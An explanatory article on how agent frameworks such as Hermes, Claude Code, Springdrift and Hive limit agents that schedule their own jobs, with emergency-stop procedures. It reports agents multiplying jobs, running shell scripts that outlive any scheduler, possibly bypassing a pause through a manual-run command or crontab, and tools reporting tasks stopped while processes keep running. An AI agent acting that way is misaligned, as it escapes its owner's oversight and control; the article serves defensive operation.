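By default, an agent that Hermes starts on a schedule can't use the tool that manages jobs. Nous Research added this rule to prevent runaway scheduling loops. The owner can lift it by setting `allow_agent_scheduling: true`. Even then, the user decides which model a job runs on, so an agent can't move its own work to a more expensive one.

Claude Code lets a session create up to 50 scheduled tasks at once. A recurring task can last up to seven days and runs one last time before it expires.

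Springdrift, an experimental system for agents that run for weeks, limits activity instead. The agent can create and change its own reminders, appointments and recurring tasks (Brady, *Springdrift*, 2026). By default, the system allows 500,000 tokens and 20 autonomous cycles an hour. A cycle is one pass from an input to a finished response. Once the agent reaches either limit, Springdrift skips jobs until the hourly window moves on.

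| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes: no job management in scheduled runs | Multiplication through Hermes's own scheduler | Loops that the agent starts in a shell |
| Hermes: the user chooses the model | The price of each run | The number of runs |
| Hermes: an optional cap on parallel jobs | The load at any moment | The total number of runs |
| Claude Code: 50 tasks per session | The number of stored tasks | How often they run; tasks in other sessions |
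| Claude Code: seven-day expiry | The life of a forgotten task | Tasks that someone or something keeps recreating |
| Springdrift: 20 cycles an hour | The rate of autonomous work | Harm from a single run |
| Springdrift: 500,000 tokens an hour | Sudden spending | Slow, steady waste |

Hermes's default would stop the backup check that doubles every night at the first copy. In a Claude Code session, the same job would reach 32 copies after five nights and hit the limit of 50 on the sixth. The seven-day expiry wouldn't end the problem, because each copy has its own seven days, and whenever one expired, another could schedule a replacement.

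Springdrift's two limits would hold the agent to 20 cycles an hour but let the list of jobs keep growing. If 1,024 jobs came due in the same hour and each took one cycle, the system would skip 1,004, perhaps including the only important one. Essential jobs therefore need a reserved share of the limit, or a separate scheduler that the agent's jobs can't fill.

The nine-day conversation would have stayed within Springdrift's token limit, since 280 tokens an hour is less than a thousandth of the budget. An expiry date would guard better against that failure. A seven-day limit would have removed the cron job that checked for new messages, but it would not have ended the conversation, which ran on Discord messages.

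None of these limits would have stopped the two shell scripts, because no scheduler started them. An agent with a shell may also be able to add a line to the system's crontab even if its own scheduling tool is switched off. On systems that use `/etc/cron.deny`, an administrator can prevent this by listing the agent's account in that file. Ending background scripts, however, requires control over the agent's processes.

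The size of a limit matters as much as its type. Springdrift's default budget adds up to 12 million tokens a day, while Brady's installation used about 10.8 million in its entire 23-day trial, so a runaway job could use more in one day than that agent did in the whole trial and still stay within the limit. Brady reports on one installation with one operator and didn't test the system with individual parts removed, so the defaults are an untested starting point. An owner could set the budget at two or three times what the agent uses in a busy hour.

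Claude Code's seven-day expiry also allows a task scheduled for every minute to run up to 10,080 times. In practice it would run less often, because a scheduled prompt waits until Claude has finished its current response, and Anthropic says several missed runs produce only one late run.

Springdrift also runs all its tests for hidden commands on input from the scheduler, while instructions the operator types skip some of them. It shows the agent its pending and overdue jobs at the start of each cycle, so the agent has a chance to notice that a job already exists before creating a duplicate.

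### What an agent gains by scheduling its own work

The main benefit of self-scheduling is timely follow-up. If the backup check runs at 03:00 and finds the backup still in progress, the agent can schedule another check at 04:00 instead of reporting a failure. With a fixed schedule, the owner would have to choose between a false alarm and a day's delay.

An agent can also adjust how often it works. When a user starts a loop in Claude Code without giving an interval, Claude chooses a delay between one minute and one hour after each run. It waits less while a software build is finishing and longer when nothing is happening, and it prints its reason for each delay.

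These loops also have a safer default than cron jobs, which continue until someone removes them. A self-paced loop continues only if Claude keeps scheduling new runs. If Claude neither schedules the next run nor ends the loop, Claude Code tries once more about 20 minutes later, and the loop ends if Claude again fails to schedule a run.

Nous Research suggests a third use, a "cron librarian" that reads the whole job list and updates, removes or creates jobs as needed. It could find the duplicate backup checks, but it could also delete the real backup job at 3 am, so it should start by sending the owner a list of proposed changes.

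Hermes puts jobs that a scheduled agent creates in the same list as the user's own, with no special owner. The user can edit or delete them as usual, but neither the user nor the librarian can tell from ownership which jobs an agent added. This makes the librarian's task harder. Giving those jobs names that start with `agent-` would help.

If an owner turns on agent scheduling, the easiest protection to add is a better prompt. Nous Research advises telling the agent to list the existing jobs and update one by its ID rather than create a new job on each run. With that instruction, the backup check should remain a single job.

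A prompt can fail, however, and the Hermes setting is a single on/off switch. A separate write-time gate could enforce narrower rules:

- a scheduled run may create one-off jobs but not recurring ones;
- each run may create at most one;
- a chain of follow-ups ends after three jobs;
- every job an agent creates has an end date.

The limit on chains requires each job to record which job created it and how many jobs came before it in the chain. Springdrift does something similar when agents delegate work to other agents, allowing three levels by default. Under these rules, the agent could repeat the backup check at 04:00, 05:00 and 06:00, and would then have to report the problem.

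### Leaving the timing to a supervisor

Alternatively, agents can do the work while ordinary software decides when they start. Anderson (2026) recommends this in *The AI Codebase Maturity Model*, after using coding agents to maintain KubeStellar Console, an open-source dashboard for Kubernetes.

Anderson's agents originally used loops and timers in their own software to keep running. Permission prompts interrupted sessions, rate limits ended them, and some loops stopped without an error. Anderson would wake up to find that every agent had been idle for hours. A cap on the number of jobs doesn't prevent this, because the jobs were stopping rather than multiplying.

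Anderson then built Hive, which moves the scheduling into systemd and cron. Each agent reads a file of instructions, does its task and waits. Every five minutes, a program called the governor counts the open issues and proposed code changes, then sets how often each agent starts. The agent that scans for new problems starts every 10 minutes if more than 20 items are waiting, every 15 minutes for 3 to 20 items, and every 30 minutes for two or fewer.

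An agent in this arrangement doesn't need permission to create jobs, so the owner can withhold it. The agent may still influence its own schedule by opening more issues, because a longer queue makes the governor start it more often. But a person sets the 10-minute minimum interval, which limits the scanning agent to 144 starts a day.

Hive also stops working on an issue after three failed attempts and notifies the operator. Anderson found that without this limit, an agent would try to fix the same impossible problem every 15 minutes forever. If an agent keeps crashing, Hive eventually stops restarting it and sends a request for help.

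Automation can easily defeat an expiry date. Hive, for example, restarts its agent sessions every six days, just before Claude Code's recurring tasks would expire. This would keep forgotten jobs running as well as wanted ones. Renewal is a useful safeguard only if somebody decides that the job is still needed.

Anderson says the move to systemd eliminated the loop failures, but the evidence comes from about a week of running Hive on one project, under the maintainer who built it. In that time Hive closed at least 36 issues and merged at least 20 code changes, with no reported production incidents. Anderson also credits Hive with a surge in April, when merged changes doubled to 81 a day. Hive can't have caused that increase if its count of 20 is close to complete, because about 2,100 changes were merged that month.

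The complaint about unreliable loops is more convincing because Shapira and colleagues had similar trouble with a different product. Both accounts date from the first four months of 2026, and later versions may have fixed the faults. Even if they have, there is still reason to use an outside supervisor, because a systemd timer keeps working when an agent crashes or runs out of tokens.

On the example server, the nightly backup and the monthly clean-up should therefore stay in cron or systemd, where the agent can't change them by itself. The agent can schedule its own follow-up checks, since missing one does little harm.

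### Stopping everything at once

An owner who finds hundreds of unexpected jobs needs to stop them all before working out which to keep. Hermes's emergency stop, `hermes pause`, blocks scheduled runs from the built-in scheduler, from an outside hosted scheduler and from the process that catches up on missed runs. Hermes sends the hosted scheduler a request to retry after 60 seconds, so its jobs aren't lost.

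The stop doesn't end current runs, and anyone with access can still start a job by hand, which is useful for testing a repair. If the owner has allowed agent scheduling, a current run could probably keep creating jobs, which would start after the owner lifted the stop. An agent with a shell might also start a job with `hermes cron run`, since Hermes treats that command as a manual override.

For the doubling backup check, the owner should work in this order:

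1. Run `hermes pause --reason "duplicate backup checks"`.
2. Set `allow_agent_scheduling` back to `false`.
3. Cancel any runs in progress.
4. Save the list of jobs, then delete the duplicates.
5. Correct the prompt of the remaining job.
6. Run `hermes resume`.

Resuming before the fourth step would release every duplicate that had come due in the meantime.

Claude Code has a more complete switch for its session scheduler. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` removes the scheduling tools and the `/loop` command and stops existing tasks from running. Programs normally read environment variables when they start, so the user will probably have to restart an open session. The switch doesn't cover tasks in the desktop app or the cloud.

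Closing the terminal is a less dependable way to stop Claude Code's tasks. Loops in a background session keep running without a terminal. If the session ends, resuming it restores most scheduled tasks that haven't expired. Pressing Ctrl+C twice to leave a background session doesn't stop a waiting loop, so the user has to press Esc first.

A message that a task has stopped isn't proof either. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and two similar tools, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that a task's ID refers to a wrapper, an outer program that starts the real one. The tool can therefore report that it has stopped a task while the real program is still running. The finding doesn't show how often this happens.

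After any emergency stop, the owner should check the operating system's own list of processes. If the agent has a separate account called `agent`, this command shows everything still running under it:

```
ps -u agent -o pid,etime,args
```

The list shows how long each process has been running, so a script that has run for nine days stands out. It would also have shown the two endless scripts in Shapira and colleagues' test, which were not in any scheduler's job list.
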